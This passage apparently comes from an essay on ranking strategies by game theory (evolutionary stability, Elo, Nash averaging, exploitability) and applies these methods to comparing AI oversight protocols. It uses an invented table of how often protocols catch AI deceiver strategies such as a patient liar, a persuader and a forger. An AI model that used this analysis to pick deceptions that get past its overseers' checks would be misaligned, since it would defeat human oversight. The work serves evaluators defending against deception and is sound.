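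Bendor and Swistak therefore ranked the passing strategies by the size of the invasion each can withstand. No strategy can withstand every group of invaders as large as itself. But as *w* approaches 1, strategies that never defect first and always retaliate at once, such as Tit for Tat, can withstand any group that makes up less than about half of the population. The earlier example with unconditional cooperators fits this result, since Tit for Tat needs a share of 1/(2*w*) there, which is 56% when *w* is 0.9 and approaches one half as *w* approaches 1. Bendor and Swistak also found that any strategy with this maximum resistance must cooperate with its copies on all but a finite number of moves.

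This is the best defence yet of Axelrod's conclusions, since it shows an advantage for cooperative, retaliating strategies that doesn't depend on which programs people happened to submit. But it covers only a single invasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a series of small invasions, each harmless, could reduce the residents to less than half of the population, and a further group could then overthrow them.

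The result also depends on how players change strategy. In Boyd and Lorberbaum's example, Tit for Two Tats grows only slightly faster than Tit for Tat under the replicator equation, and only while suspicious players remain. If everyone copies whoever scored highest in the last generation, Tit for Two Tats replaces Tit for Tat at once. Bendor and Swistak proved that, when games are long enough, no unrandomised strategy that reacts only to how its current opponent has treated it can remain stable under every rule for changing strategy.

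A strategy that also watches how other players treat each other can resist every newcomer. In one such strategy, called conformity, a player begins by regarding everyone as a friend. A friend remains one only by cooperating with all other friends and defecting against all foes. Unconditional cooperators stop being friends as soon as they cooperate with a defector, so they cannot replace the residents while defectors are present. This strategy requires everyone to know what happens in games they don't play.

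### No strategy wins for good

In *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, García and van Veelen (2018) study players who know only their own games. García and van Veelen call an invasion indirect when a newcomer that only ties with the residents makes it possible for a second newcomer to invade that couldn't have done so alone. For example, unconditional cooperators can let in permanent defectors. If games are long enough and any strategy can appear, every Nash equilibrium can be invaded indirectly.

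Permanent defection is no safer from newcomers than cooperation is. Suspicious Tit for Tat can drift into a population of permanent defectors because it cooperates only after its opponent does. Once Suspicious Tit for Tat is common enough, a third strategy that cooperates twice and then copies its opponent can spread, since two cooperative moves are enough to get the suspicious players to cooperate.

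García and van Veelen tested this with simulated populations of 512 and 1,024. They represented strategies as simple machines with any number of internal states, and used a continuation probability of 0.75 and a payoff of 4 instead of 5 for defecting against a cooperator. Mutations could add a state, delete a state, or change what a machine did in a given state. The populations alternated between cooperation and defection. García and van Veelen expect the same cycles however sophisticated the players are, and argue that the level of cooperation depends more on which mutations are likely.

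Ranking by stability therefore still depends on a list of possible newcomers, although it was supposed to make a list of possible opponents unnecessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund encountered this problem. In 1992 they simulated error-prone strategies that react only to the opponent's last move. When the starting mix included a strategy close to Tit for Tat, a more generous version that forgives about a quarter of defections took over, and they thought evolution would stop there. The next year they let strategies react to their own last move as well. Steady cooperation emerged in 90% of the runs, but in nearly 92% of those the dominant strategy was close to "win-stay, lose-shift", which repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and switches after a 1 or 0.

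García and Traulsen found a smaller effect of the same kind. Many models include only Tit for Tat, unconditional cooperation and permanent defection. When García and Traulsen added every other strategy that reacts to the opponent's last move, the population cooperated somewhat less. They recommend including all strategies of a given complexity, at least as a check, rather than only a few hand-picked ones.

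### Winning matches and lasting in a population

A strategy can come out ahead in its matches and still disappear. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson described the zero-determinant strategies, the family to which ZDGTFT-2 belongs. One example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is Extort-2. It cooperates with probability 7/8 after both players cooperated, 7/16 after only it did, 3/8 after only its opponent did, and never after both defected. In an endlessly repeated game these probabilities guarantee, whatever the opponent does, that

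own average − 1 = 2 × (opponent's average − 1).

The two averages can't both be below 1, so Extort-2 never scores less than its opponent. Against an unconditional cooperator, it averages 3.5 points per move and the cooperator averages 2.25. But when Extort-2 plays another Extort-2 player, both must satisfy the equation, so each averages 1. An unconditional cooperator entering a population of Extort-2 players therefore earns 2.25 per move while the residents earn about 1, and its strategy spreads.

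Gen-2, a generous strategy from the same family, does the reverse. It cooperates with probabilities 1, 9/16, 1/2 and 1/8 in the same four situations, which guarantees that its average falls short of 3 by twice as much as its opponent's does, so it can never outscore an opponent. Two copies of Gen-2 average 3 each, and no newcomer can average more than 3 against it, so it meets the first condition for stability, which Extort-2 fails.

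With only two players, lowering the opponent's payoff helps a player as much as raising their own. In a large population it helps very little, because the player's strategy is competing with everyone else's. In 2013, Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze replied to Press and Dyson that zero-determinant strategies are not evolutionarily stable. García and van Veelen add that extortion can help cooperation get started, although it is never the final outcome of evolution.

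### Protocols and deceivers as two populations

So far every strategy has belonged to a single population, where it could meet copies of itself. Oversight involves two populations, protocols and deceivers, and each strategy meets only strategies from the other population. Developers might move to the protocols that catch more deception, while training might strengthen the deceptions that judges accept. Each population would then follow its own replicator equation, in which a strategy's score depends on the shares of strategies in the other population.

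This makes the second condition for stability irrelevant, since it concerns how newcomers do against each other. Nothing now drives out a newcomer that ties with the residents. As a result, a pair of strategies in two populations is evolutionarily stable exactly when it is a strict Nash equilibrium, meaning each strategy is the only best response to the other. Szabó and Fáth report that Reinhard Selten proved this in 1980. A strategy that randomises can't be part of such a pair, because in equilibrium all the fixed strategies it mixes do equally well, so a newcomer that always plays one of them ties.

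In the Hawk–Dove game, playing Hawk half the time is no longer stable under this rule. Suppose one population consists of territory owners and the other of intruders, and owners meet only intruders. If owners play Hawk slightly more than half the time, intruders do better as Doves, which makes Hawk even better for owners. Eventually one population plays only Hawk and the other plays only Dove.

The invented score table from the first section has no stable pair of protocol and deceiver. The persuader does best against B, C does best against the persuader, the patient liar does best against C, and B does best against the patient liar, which completes a cycle. A can't be part of a stable pair either, because the patient liar is the best deceiver against it, and B and C both catch more of the patient liar's answers than A does.

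Following the two populations over time still shows that A dies out. The patient liar gets more past every protocol than the crude liar does, so the crude liar gradually disappears. C catches both remaining deceivers more often than A does (30% against 20% for one, 80% against 50% for the other), so A disappears too. A had the highest average in the pool with two extra crude liars, but an evaluator who had asked what deceivers would do next would have given that result little weight.

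B and C both survive under the replicator equation, and their shares rise and fall in a loop with those of the patient liar and the persuader. The table has a randomised equilibrium, but the populations circle it without getting closer. Someone comparing B and C would therefore recommend C when persuaders are common and B when patient liars are common.

### Stable protocols can be poor ones

Suppose nobody had thought of protocol B. The patient liar would be the best deceiver against both A and C, and C would do better than A against the patient liar. C and the patient liar would then be a strict equilibrium and, by Selten's theorem, an evolutionarily stable pair. Yet C would let through 70% of the deceptive answers. The pair's stability would mean only that neither side had a better option available, and it would end as soon as somebody proposed B.

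The problem is worse in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where permanent defection is stable in Bendor and Swistak's sense even though everyone earns 1 point per move when they could all earn 3. Their work on invasion sizes does separate such strategies from better ones, but the better strategies' advantage comes from what cooperating players gain together. When one side's loss is the other's gain, an overseer and a deceiver have no such shared gain, so this result gives no reason to expect better protocols to be more stable.

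The drift argument carries over better. Tit for Tat's readiness to retaliate has no effect in a population of cooperators, so players can lose it without any immediate change in their scores. If being ready to retaliate lowers a player's score, selection favors losing it, and the loss doesn't depend on chance. García and Traulsen describe a model by Imhof and colleagues in which Tit for Tat's score is reduced slightly for its complexity, and unconditional cooperators replace it.

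An expensive check in an oversight protocol could be lost in the same way. If no current deceiver does anything the check would catch, the protocol scores the same without it and costs less to run, so a developer may reasonably drop it. The check improves the score only against the kind of deceiver it was designed to catch. To judge whether the check is worth keeping, an evaluator has to include that kind of deceiver in the comparison, even if nobody has seen one for a long time.

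## Ranking by equilibrium: letting the results choose the weights

Keeping rare deceivers in a comparison changes every protocol's plain average, because each deceiver takes weight from the other strategies. Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging so that evaluators could include every test they have without this side effect. Evaluators treat the table of results as a game, find a Nash equilibrium, and use its probabilities as weights. Clones then share the weight of a single strategy, and a deceiver that no well-informed AI would use gets no weight.

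### What Elo ratings leave out

Balduzzi and colleagues were partly responding to the weaknesses of Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo devised for chess and which AI researchers have used for everything from Go programs to chatbots. Each player has a single rating *r*, and the predicted probability that player *i* beats player *j* is

1 / (1 + 10^((*r*ⱼ − *r*ᵢ)/400)).

A 100-point lead therefore means a 64% chance of winning. After each game, the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the formula gave it a lower chance of winning.

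Under this formula, odds multiply. If A is a 3-to-1 favourite over B, and B is a 3-to-1 favourite over C, then A must be a 9-to-1 favourite over C. No set of ratings can describe a cycle. In rock-paper-scissors, all three ratings are equal, so the predicted chance is 50% in every pairing, although the winner of each pairing is certain.

Cycles also occur between serious competitors. Balduzzi and colleagues fitted Elo ratings to the results of eight Go programs, including two versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo and a rival called Zen. One version of AlphaGo relied on a value network, which estimates who is winning, and the other on a policy network, which suggests moves.

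| Pairing | Actual win rate | Elo prediction | Extended Elo prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-network AlphaGo against policy-network AlphaGo | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy-network AlphaGo against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value-network AlphaGo | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. The extended version gives each player two more numbers, which are enough to describe a simple cycle, and it predicted the favourite correctly in all three.

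The extension rests on a way of splitting any table of results into an ordered part and a cyclic part. Let *a*ᵢⱼ be the margin by which *i* beats *j*, so that *a*ⱼᵢ = −*a*ᵢⱼ, and let *r*ᵢ be player *i*'s average margin over all the players, counting a zero against itself. Then

*a*ᵢⱼ = (*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ) + *c*ᵢⱼ.

The difference *r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ is the ordered part and *c*ᵢⱼ is the cyclic part. Each player's cyclic margins add up to zero, so they don't affect that player's average margin. Balduzzi and colleagues measure margins in log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and prove that Elo ratings can reproduce the win rates exactly only when the cyclic part is zero.

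The log-odds of a certain win are infinite, so for the three Go programs it is easier to measure margins in percentage points above 50. The value-network version beats the policy-network version by 20, the policy-network version beats Zen by 50, and Zen beats the value-network version by 10. The average margins are 10 for the policy-network version, 3.3 for the value-network version and −13.3 for Zen. Subtracting the ordered part leaves 26.7 points in each pairing, all in the direction of the cycle. That is more than the ordered gap between any two programs, so the averages leave out most of what happened between them.

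Clones can distort Elo ratings even without a cycle, as Lanctot, Larson and colleagues show in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023). In their example, A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. With one copy of each, the best-fitting ratings give A a 78% chance of beating C. With ten copies of B, that chance falls to about 63%, because most games now involve B and are close.

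### Nash averaging

For players who compete with one another, Nash averaging has four steps.

1. Put the margins in a table with a row and a column for every player.
2. Treat the table as a zero-sum game between two people. Each picks a player, possibly at random, and the first person wins the margin in the corresponding cell from the second.
3. Find the Nash equilibrium. If there are several, take the one that spreads its weight most evenly (the one with maximum entropy). There is always exactly one of these.
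4. Rate each player by its average margin against opponents drawn with the equilibrium weights.

If one player beats all the others, it gets all the weight, and each player's rating is its result against that player. If every player's average margin is zero, as in rock-paper-scissors, the weights are equal.

Balduzzi and colleagues show what a clone does with three players in a cycle. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with log-odds of 4.6, which is a win rate of about 99%. All three plain averages are zero. Now add a second copy of C. The averages become

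A: (0 + 4.6 − 4.6 − 4.6)/4 = −1.15

B: (−4.6 + 0 + 4.6 + 4.6)/4 = 1.15

and both copies of C stay at zero. B appears to be the best player only because the player it beats is there twice. The equilibrium weights were one third each before the copy arrived. Afterwards A and B keep their thirds and the two copies of C get one sixth each, so every Nash average is still zero.

The method also works when agents face tasks instead of each other. One side picks agents to make the score high, and the other picks tasks to make it low. Balduzzi and colleagues tried this on published scores for 20 agents in 54 Atari video games, with each game's scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The agents included a human player and a program that pressed buttons at random. The human tied for first with several learning programs. Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that AI had not yet surpassed people at Atari, and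 that programs had looked superhuman because the collection contained too many games that suited them.

That conclusion rests mostly on four of the 54 games, which had 95% of the weight. The tie is also less of a coincidence than it looks, because all the options a player mixes in equilibrium do equally well.

### Solving the invented score table

In the invented table, the crude liar and then protocol A drop out, as they did when the two populations evolved. Suppose the AI plays the patient liar with probability *q* and the persuader otherwise. B then catches 55*q* + 45(1 − *q*) percent of deceptive answers and C catches 30*q* + 80(1 − *q*). If one rate were higher, the overseer would use only that protocol, and the AI would switch to the strategy that protocol catches less often. The rates are equal when *q* is 7/12, so the AI plays the patient liar 7/12 of the time and the persuader 5/12.

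| Average score (invented figures) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 55 | 53.3 | 60 |
| Equal weights, two extra crude liars | 71 | 56 | 64 |
| Equilibrium weights, any number of crude liars | 32.5 | 50.8 | 50.8 |

Adding more crude or patient liars would not change the result, because the crude liar has zero weight and the 7/12 weight would be split among the patient liars.

The same calculation for the overseer gives B a probability of 5/6 and C a probability of 1/6. This mixture catches 61.7% of deceptive answers from the crude liar and 50.8% from each of the patient liar and the persuader, and 50.8% is the highest rate any mixture can guarantee.

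B and C each score 50.8% against an AI that mixes two deceptions in equilibrium proportions, but this tie does not make them interchangeable. Against an AI that knew which protocol it faced, B would fall to its minimum of 45% and C to its minimum of 30%. A ranking by exploitability reflects this difference.

### Beyond two-player zero-sum games

Nash averaging's guarantees hold only when two players have exactly opposed interests. This is a problem for comparing language models, because if one player picks the tasks that produce the lowest scores, a task that no model can do gets all the weight and every model ties at zero. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore sets up a game with three players. Two pick models and try to outscore each other. The third picks the task and is rewarded by the size of the difference between the two models' scores, so it has no reason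 to choose a task that is impossible or easy for every model.

Games like this can have several Nash equilibria that lead to different ratings, and choosing the most even one no longer protects against clones. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 point and the other gains 1. If neither swerves, both lose 12. In two of the equilibria, one driver always swerves and the other never does. In the third, which is the most even, each swerves with probability 11/12. But if "go straight" appears twice among each driver's options, the driver who never swerves can split the probability between the two copies. The lopsided equilibria then count as more even than the third, so the ratings change even though the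 duplicate option makes no difference to the game.

Marris and colleagues avoid having to choose an equilibrium. They use a looser concept, the coarse correlated equilibrium, in which a single random draw tells all the players what to do and nobody would gain on average by ignoring the draw and always making the same choice. Let σ(*a*) be the probability of drawing the combination of choices *a*. The deviation rating of a strategy *s* is what its player would gain by always using it:

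rating(*s*) = Σₐ σ(*a*) × [score if the player switches to *s* − score in *a*].

In equilibrium no rating is above zero. Marris and colleagues look for the equilibrium that makes the highest rating as low as possible, fix the ratings of the strategies that reach this limit, and repeat with the others. Several equilibria may remain, but they all give the same ratings. Adding a clone has no effect because it only repeats a condition that the equilibrium already had to meet. Adding a strategy that only mixes existing ones has no effect either.

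In a two-player zero-sum game, deviation ratings are Nash averages minus a constant. In the invented table, B and C would be rated 0 and A −18.3. The extra generality of deviation ratings would matter in an oversight comparison that also counted what each protocol costs to run, because the AI does not gain what the overseer spends, so the game would no longer be zero-sum. But the equilibrium behind these ratings allows players to share a random draw, which an overseer and a deceiver would not normally do, so it is a less natural description of their behavior.

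The three-player design also suits oversight less well than it suits language models, because a deceiver tries to get its answer accepted, whether or not that separates good protocols from bad ones. If some deceiver got past every protocol 95% of the time, the two-player equilibrium would give it nearly all the weight and score the protocols almost equally. Those scores would help little in choosing between the protocols, but the developer could correctly conclude from them that none should be relied on.

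### Language models re-rated

Liu and colleagues tested whether equilibrium ratings stay stable when someone deliberately skews the pool of prompts. They compared 17 language models on 500 prompts, with Gemini 1.5 Pro judging which of two models had answered each prompt better. Equilibrium and Elo ratings initially produced similar orders, with Gemini 1.5 Pro first and a few models one or two places apart. They then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro had done badly. Its Elo rank had dropped a long way after 250 copies, but its equilibrium rank was still first after 500.

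The experiment is good evidence that the method resists stuffing, but not that Gemini 1.5 Pro was the best model, because it was also the judge, and Liu and colleagues warn that it may have favoured its own answers. Their guarantee covers only exact copies. They found that the ranking degraded gradually with near-copies.

They also simulated developers chasing a rating, with each new model chosen to get the highest rating on the existing prompts. Under Elo, the models increasingly specialised in whichever skill the first prompts happened to test most, whereas under equilibrium ratings they kept improving across the range of skills. Developers who tune an oversight protocol against an average over known deceivers might specialise in the same way.

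Marris and colleagues rated models on LiveBench, a collection of 18 tasks, using results from August 2024. Plain averages and Elo ratings were nearly identical and put the models in a clear order. Under deviation ratings, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and Gemini 1.5 Pro tied for first place. Each was especially strong at a particular task, such as Claude at writing code and Gemini at summarising. Marris and colleagues think the tie is correct, because ranking such models requires deciding which tasks matter more.

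They also returned to Atari with newer programs, three of which tied for first place in the three-player game. The human player, who had shared first place in 2018, came seventh out of 20. A plain average would have put the human 18th.

### Small changes and missing deceivers

Equilibrium weights can jump when a score barely changes. Suppose protocol B caught 54% of the persuader's deceptive answers instead of 45%. B and C would then tie at 54.5. If B caught 56%, the AI would do best against B as the patient liar, because B catches only 55% of the patient liar's answers. B is also the best protocol against the patient liar, so all the weight would fall on that strategy, and C's score would drop from 54.5 to 30. With 400 test questions, the standard error of B's catch rate against the persuader would be about 2.5 points, so an evaluator could not tell the two cases apart.

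In this example, the result the overseer can guarantee rises only from 54.5% to 55%. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that, in general, the old equilibrium strategy is still almost unbeatable after a small change in the table. They concede that such a change can still alter the weights substantially. An equilibrium calculated from noisy scores is therefore a reasonable guide to which mixture of protocols to use, but it doesn't reliably show how far behind the other protocols are.

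Untested deceivers are a more serious problem, because a strategy missing from the table gets no weight, however effective it would be. Suppose somebody finds a fourth deceiver, and A catches 90% of its deceptive answers, B 20% and C 40%. In the new equilibrium, the AI plays the patient liar two thirds of the time and the fourth deceiver one third. A and B now tie for first place with 43.3, and C scores 33.3. A had been far behind the other two, so a developer who trusted the earlier equilibrium might have stopped working on it.

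Nash averaging makes duplicate deceivers in a pool harmless, so evaluators can add deceivers freely, but it doesn't help them find the ones they have missed. Methods that train new deceivers against the current equilibrium address this problem.

The agents in a comparison also affect the weights. Lanctot and colleagues applied Nash averaging to eight Atari programs and found a four-way tie, with all the weight on four of 54 games. They then added a random player and a human. The human replaced one of the four programs in the tie, and only one of the four original games kept any weight. Adding a protocol to an oversight comparison could likewise change which deceivers receive weight.

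### Who should set the weights?

Lanctot and colleagues object to the principle as well. If copies of a task don't affect the ranking, an evaluator can't give an important task more weight by including it more often. The equilibrium may then put more weight on a task that the evaluator cares little about. Their clearest example is AgentBench, which tests language models as agents in eight environments. GPT-4 came first in nearly all of them, but Nash averaging put 86.5% of the weight on online shopping, where GPT-4 did not come first. This tied GPT-4 with the generally weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo.

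They propose voting instead. Each task is a voter that ranks the agents, and a voting rule combines the rankings. The evaluator can give important tasks more votes and doesn't have to compare scores from tasks with different scales. They favour a rule called maximal lotteries. For each pair of agents, the rule counts how many more tasks rank the first above the second than the reverse, then finds the equilibrium of the game with these margins as payoffs. Cloned agents are still harmless under this rule, but cloned tasks count in full.

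Liu and colleagues reply that protection on one side is not enough when anybody can submit prompts. The invented table supports this. If each deceiver has one vote, C beats both A and B by two votes to one. But A wins if two more crude liars are added, and B wins if two more patient liars are added, just as with the plain average. Marris and colleagues add that voting ignores the size of each difference. C's 30-point lead over A against the persuader counts the same as its 10-point lead against the patient liar.

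Equilibrium weights leave the evaluator with less control, but the scores can still reflect how much each strategy matters. Suppose accepting an answer from the persuader does twice as much harm as accepting one from the patient liar or the crude liar. The mixture that minimises expected harm then uses C about 68% of the time instead of 17%, however many clones are in the pool. The evaluator cannot use the scores to enter a belief about how common each strategy is, so someone with good evidence that nearly all deceivers will be crude liars has to set that evidence aside to use equilibrium weights.

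In *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026) measured how well different methods recover a known ranking. They simulated eight agents and 50 tasks, and gave each task a randomly altered version of the true ranking. Each method then estimated the true ranking from noisy scores. When the tasks mostly agreed, Nash averaging had an average error of 0.124 for the top three places over 10,000 rounds, on a scale from 0 to 1. The error was 0.009 for Elo and 0.003 for a plain average. With real Atari scores, Nash averaging and the plain average both had errors of about 0.24, compared with 0.03 for Elo.

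Nash averaging does poorly in these results because the equilibrium puts its weight on the tasks where agents score lowest, and those may be the tasks that disagree most with the others. But the test assumes that the right ranking is the one the tasks broadly agree on. For Atari, Lanctot and colleagues defined the truth as the ranking that disagrees least with the individual games. That target is sensible if each task imperfectly measures one underlying ability, but it is wrong if an opponent gets to choose the task, since a protocol that does well against most deceivers may still let through the one the AI picks.

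### Cycles among strong strategies

Equilibrium weighting matters most when the cyclic part of the results is large. If competitors fall into a strict order, the plain average finds that order too. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) studied how the amount of cycling depends on skill. For games such as tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on a tiny board, they generated about a thousand programs of varying strength, including some that tried to lose, and recorded the results of every pairing. They then found the equilibrium, set aside the programs in it as the top group, and repeated this with the rest. A large group means many different strategies of similar strength beat one another in cycles.

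In all the games that people play, the groups were largest at middling skill and shrank towards the top and bottom, like a spinning top. Some cycling remained among the strongest programs. On the three-by-three Go board, for example, the best play still required a mixture of styles.

The cycles in the middle can be enormous. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that full-sized Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. In their construction, each strategy uses its early moves to signal which one it is, then wins or loses on purpose depending on which strategy it faces. No sensible player would do this, so the proof doesn't show how much cycling a tournament would contain.

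Rankings would become more stable as protocols and deceivers improved if oversight had the same shape, but Czarnecki and colleagues also found games without it. In Blotto, two players divide their forces among several battlefields, and the groups kept growing with skill because better players had to mix more divisions. They suggest that people enjoy games in which practice reliably leads to better results, which would explain why popular games look like spinning tops, but nobody selected oversight for that property. An overseer with a limited budget has to spread checks over all the places where an answer might be false, and a deceiver who knows where the checks are can put the falsehood somewhere else. This is closer to Blotto than to Go, so better protocols may be no easier to rank than the present ones.

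## Ranking by worst case: exploitability

To rank protocols by worst case, the evaluator scores each one against the deceiver that does best against it, so nobody has to choose weights. This ranking separates protocols B and C, which tie under equilibrium weights.

### Exploitability and NashConv

The exploitability of a strategy is the distance between its floor and the best result that anybody can guarantee. Let *v*(*p*, *d*) be the percentage of deceptive answers that protocol *p* catches from deceiver *d*, and let *v*\* be the highest percentage that any protocol, or any random mixture of protocols, can guarantee. Then

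exploitability(*p*) = *v*\* − min over *d* of *v*(*p*, *d*).

In the invented table *v*\* is 50.8, the equilibrium value.

| Invented figures | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best deceiver against it | Patient liar | Persuader | Patient liar |
| Floor | 20 | 45 | 30 |
| Exploitability | 30.8 | 5.8 | 20.8 |

Because every floor is subtracted from the same number, ranking by exploitability gives the same order as ranking by floor. Exploitability also shows how much a protocol's guarantee could improve. No mixture of the three protocols can guarantee more than 5.8 points above what B guarantees alone. In a symmetric game such as rock-paper-scissors, the best anyone can guarantee is to break even, so a player's exploitability is the amount a best response wins from them.

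A related measure, NashConv, covers both sides. It adds up how far each player's strategy falls short of what that player could have guaranteed (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020, *Approximate Exploitability*). Suppose the overseer uses B and the AI is the patient liar. B falls short by 5.8 points. The patient liar falls short by 4.2 points, because an overseer who expected it would catch 55% of its answers, which is more than the AI needed to concede. NashConv is therefore 10.

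The equilibrium value *v*\* cancels out of this sum. This helps because finding *v*\* is generally as hard as solving the whole game. The overseer's best response to the patient liar catches 55%, the AI's best response to B holds the overseer to 45%, and the difference is again 10. NashConv is zero only when the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. Timbers and colleagues divide it by the number of players and call the result exploitability, which would be 5 here. The one-sided version is more useful for ranking protocols because the overseer doesn't choose the AI's strategy.

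### A fourth deceiver

Now suppose somebody invents a new strategy, the forger, which supports false answers with made-up evidence. A catches 60% of its deceptive answers, B catches 10% and C catches 40%.

| Invented figures | A | B | C | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor without the forger | 20 | 45 | 30 | 50.8 |
| Floor with the forger | 20 | 10 | 30 | 36.5 |
| Exploitability without the forger | 30.8 | 5.8 | 20.8 | 0 |
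| Exploitability with the forger | 16.5 | 26.5 | 6.5 | 0 |

B drops from first place to last, which no clone could have caused. Ranking by worst case therefore removes the problem of weights, but the worst case still depends on which deceivers are in the pool.

The old equilibrium mixture, which uses B for five sixths of questions and C for the rest, also does badly. It would catch only 15% of the forger's deceptive answers, less than A or C guarantees alone. The new best mixture uses A slightly more than half the time and B otherwise. It leaves out C, even though C now has the highest worst-case catch rate of any single protocol, because A and B are weak against different strategies.

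A's exploitability fell from 30.8 to 16.5 because the guarantee it is measured against shrank. A catches no more deception than before. An evaluator comparing results from two pools should therefore compare floors.

A protocol's worst-case score against a pool of deceivers is an upper limit on its true worst-case score, because adding new deceivers can only lower it. The size of the gap is an empirical question, and most of the evidence comes from games.

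### Poker bots

In heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, two players each hold two private cards, share five public ones, and can bet any number of their chips over four rounds. The game can have more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, too many to compute an exact best response. Developers used to compare their programs by playing them against each other in an annual competition. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, instead built an attacker they could run against any bot whose strategy they could query.

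They call the attacker local best response. It starts by treating every hand the bot could hold as equally likely. Each time the bot acts, the attacker looks up how likely the bot was to do that with each hand and updates the probabilities using Bayes' rule. It then values each possible bet on the assumption that nobody will bet again. If the pot holds *P* chips, the attacker needs *c* chips to match the bot's bet, and it considers betting *a* more, the value is

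*fP* + (1 − *f*)[*w*(*P* + *a*) − (1 − *w*)(*c* + *a*)],

where *f* is the probability that the bot folds and *w* is the probability that the attacker has the winning hand if the bot doesn't fold. The attacker takes the most valuable action, or folds if none has a positive value. This is a crude way to play, but it follows the rules of poker, so a true best response would win at least as much. The attacker's winnings are a lower bound on the bot's exploitability.

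Lisý and Bowling measured results in thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand. The margin in each match between the top three bots of the 2016 competition was less than 24 of these units. Lisý and Bowling tested four competition bots, including the second- and third-placed bots of 2016, and found that the worst opponent for each bot could win more than 3,180 from it. That is more than four times the 750 a player loses by folding every hand.

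Slumbot, which came second, had beaten Act1, which came third. The attacker reversed that order, but only in some versions.

| Attacker's winnings, by what it may do | From Slumbot | From Act1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fold or call only | 522 | 407 |
| Pot-sized and all-in bets, last two rounds | 4,020 | 2,597 |
| 56 bet sizes, all four rounds | 763 | 2,429 |
| 56 bet sizes, last two rounds | 3,763 | 3,302 |

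Judged by the highest figure for each bot, Act1 is the less exploitable of the two, as Lisý and Bowling conclude. But an evaluator who had tried only the version that bets from the start would have concluded the opposite. That version tends to bet heavily before it has learned much about the bot's hand, and it happened to lose far more by doing this against Slumbot than against Act1. All these figures are lower bounds, so a better attacker could change the order again.

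Lisý and Bowling also tested a fifth bot, which distinguished every possible hand but was designed for only two bet sizes. An attacker limited to those two sizes lost 536 per hand, but one allowed 56 sizes in the last two rounds won 2,403. Testing an oversight protocol only against the kinds of deception its designers planned for could be just as misleading.

### Learned best responses

Local best response depends on a rule of thumb about poker, but Timbers and colleagues developed a method that works in other games. If one player's strategy never changes, the other can treat that player as part of the environment and learn by trial and error. Their exploiter combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. During the search, it can query the opponent's strategy, and it samples hidden cards according to their probability given the opponent's play so far.

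The method was checked in two games small enough for an exact calculation, Liar's Dice and Leduc, a miniature form of poker. Exploiters that used neural networks recovered between 86% and 97% of the exact figure. Those that stored a separate value for every situation recovered 97% or more, but storing that many values is impossible in large games.

The same experiments show why playing against strong opponents is a poor substitute for a best response. Timbers and colleagues trained an agent in each game with a standard learning algorithm, and both agents were slightly more exploitable than random play. A near-equilibrium program won only 30% of what a best response could have won from the Leduc agent, though it won 87% in Liar's Dice. An equilibrium strategy limits its user's losses but isn't designed to exploit an opponent's mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses at random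 only breaks even on average against someone who always plays rock.

No attacker was best against every opponent. In simplified no-limit poker, local best response recovered 99% of the exploitability of a bot that always calls, while the learned exploiter recovered 69%. Against a bot that plays at random, local best response recovered 65% and the learned exploiter 99%. Local best response assumes that nobody will bet again, which is true against a bot that always calls. An evaluator would do well to run several kinds of attacker and keep the best result for each target.

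A failed attack is also hard to interpret. In chess, the exploiter learned to beat an early version of a program modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero, but not later versions. Timbers and colleagues suspect that the exploiter never won a game against the later versions, so it had no successes to learn from.

### How much a pool misses

The most damaging member of a large, varied pool may be a good enough substitute for a trained attacker. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 43 bots, most of them from competitions that Darse Billings ran in the early 2000s. Each match lasts 1,000 throws, and a bot's score is its wins minus its losses. Bots can win more than they lose by predicting their opponents, but the patterns they use to do this may make them predictable too.

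| Bot | Average score against the pool | Loss to its worst opponent in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 288.15 | 3.65 |
| Iocaine Powder | 255.00 | 5.00 |
| Phasenbott | 232.25 | 111.71 |
| Biopic | 196.36 | 36.66 |
| Random play | about 0 | 1.20 |

Greenberg does well on both measures, so a strategy can have a high average without a bad worst case. Phasenbott has a higher average than Biopic but loses three times as much to its worst opponent. Random play is the equilibrium strategy and no opponent can exploit it (the 1.20 is noise), but it wins nothing even against a bot that always plays rock.

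Lanctot and colleagues then trained eight exploiters against each bot, using two learning algorithms with four lengths of memory, and recorded the best result. The best exploiters won 420 points on average, while the worst opponents already in the pool had won 316, or 75% as much. For most bots the proportion was between 50% and 100%. A bot that loses by 100 to its worst opponent in the pool might therefore lose by anything from 100 to 200 to a trained exploiter, so bots with similar losses in the pool could easily swap ranks.

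Lanctot and colleagues judged the within-pool figure good enough for the rest of their study, since it needs far less computing. That is reasonable for a pool of 43 bots, many of them written to exploit other bots. A pool of three or four deceivers would probably miss more. The 75% is probably too high as well, because the trained exploiters give only a lower bound on the real worst case.

### Superhuman Go programs

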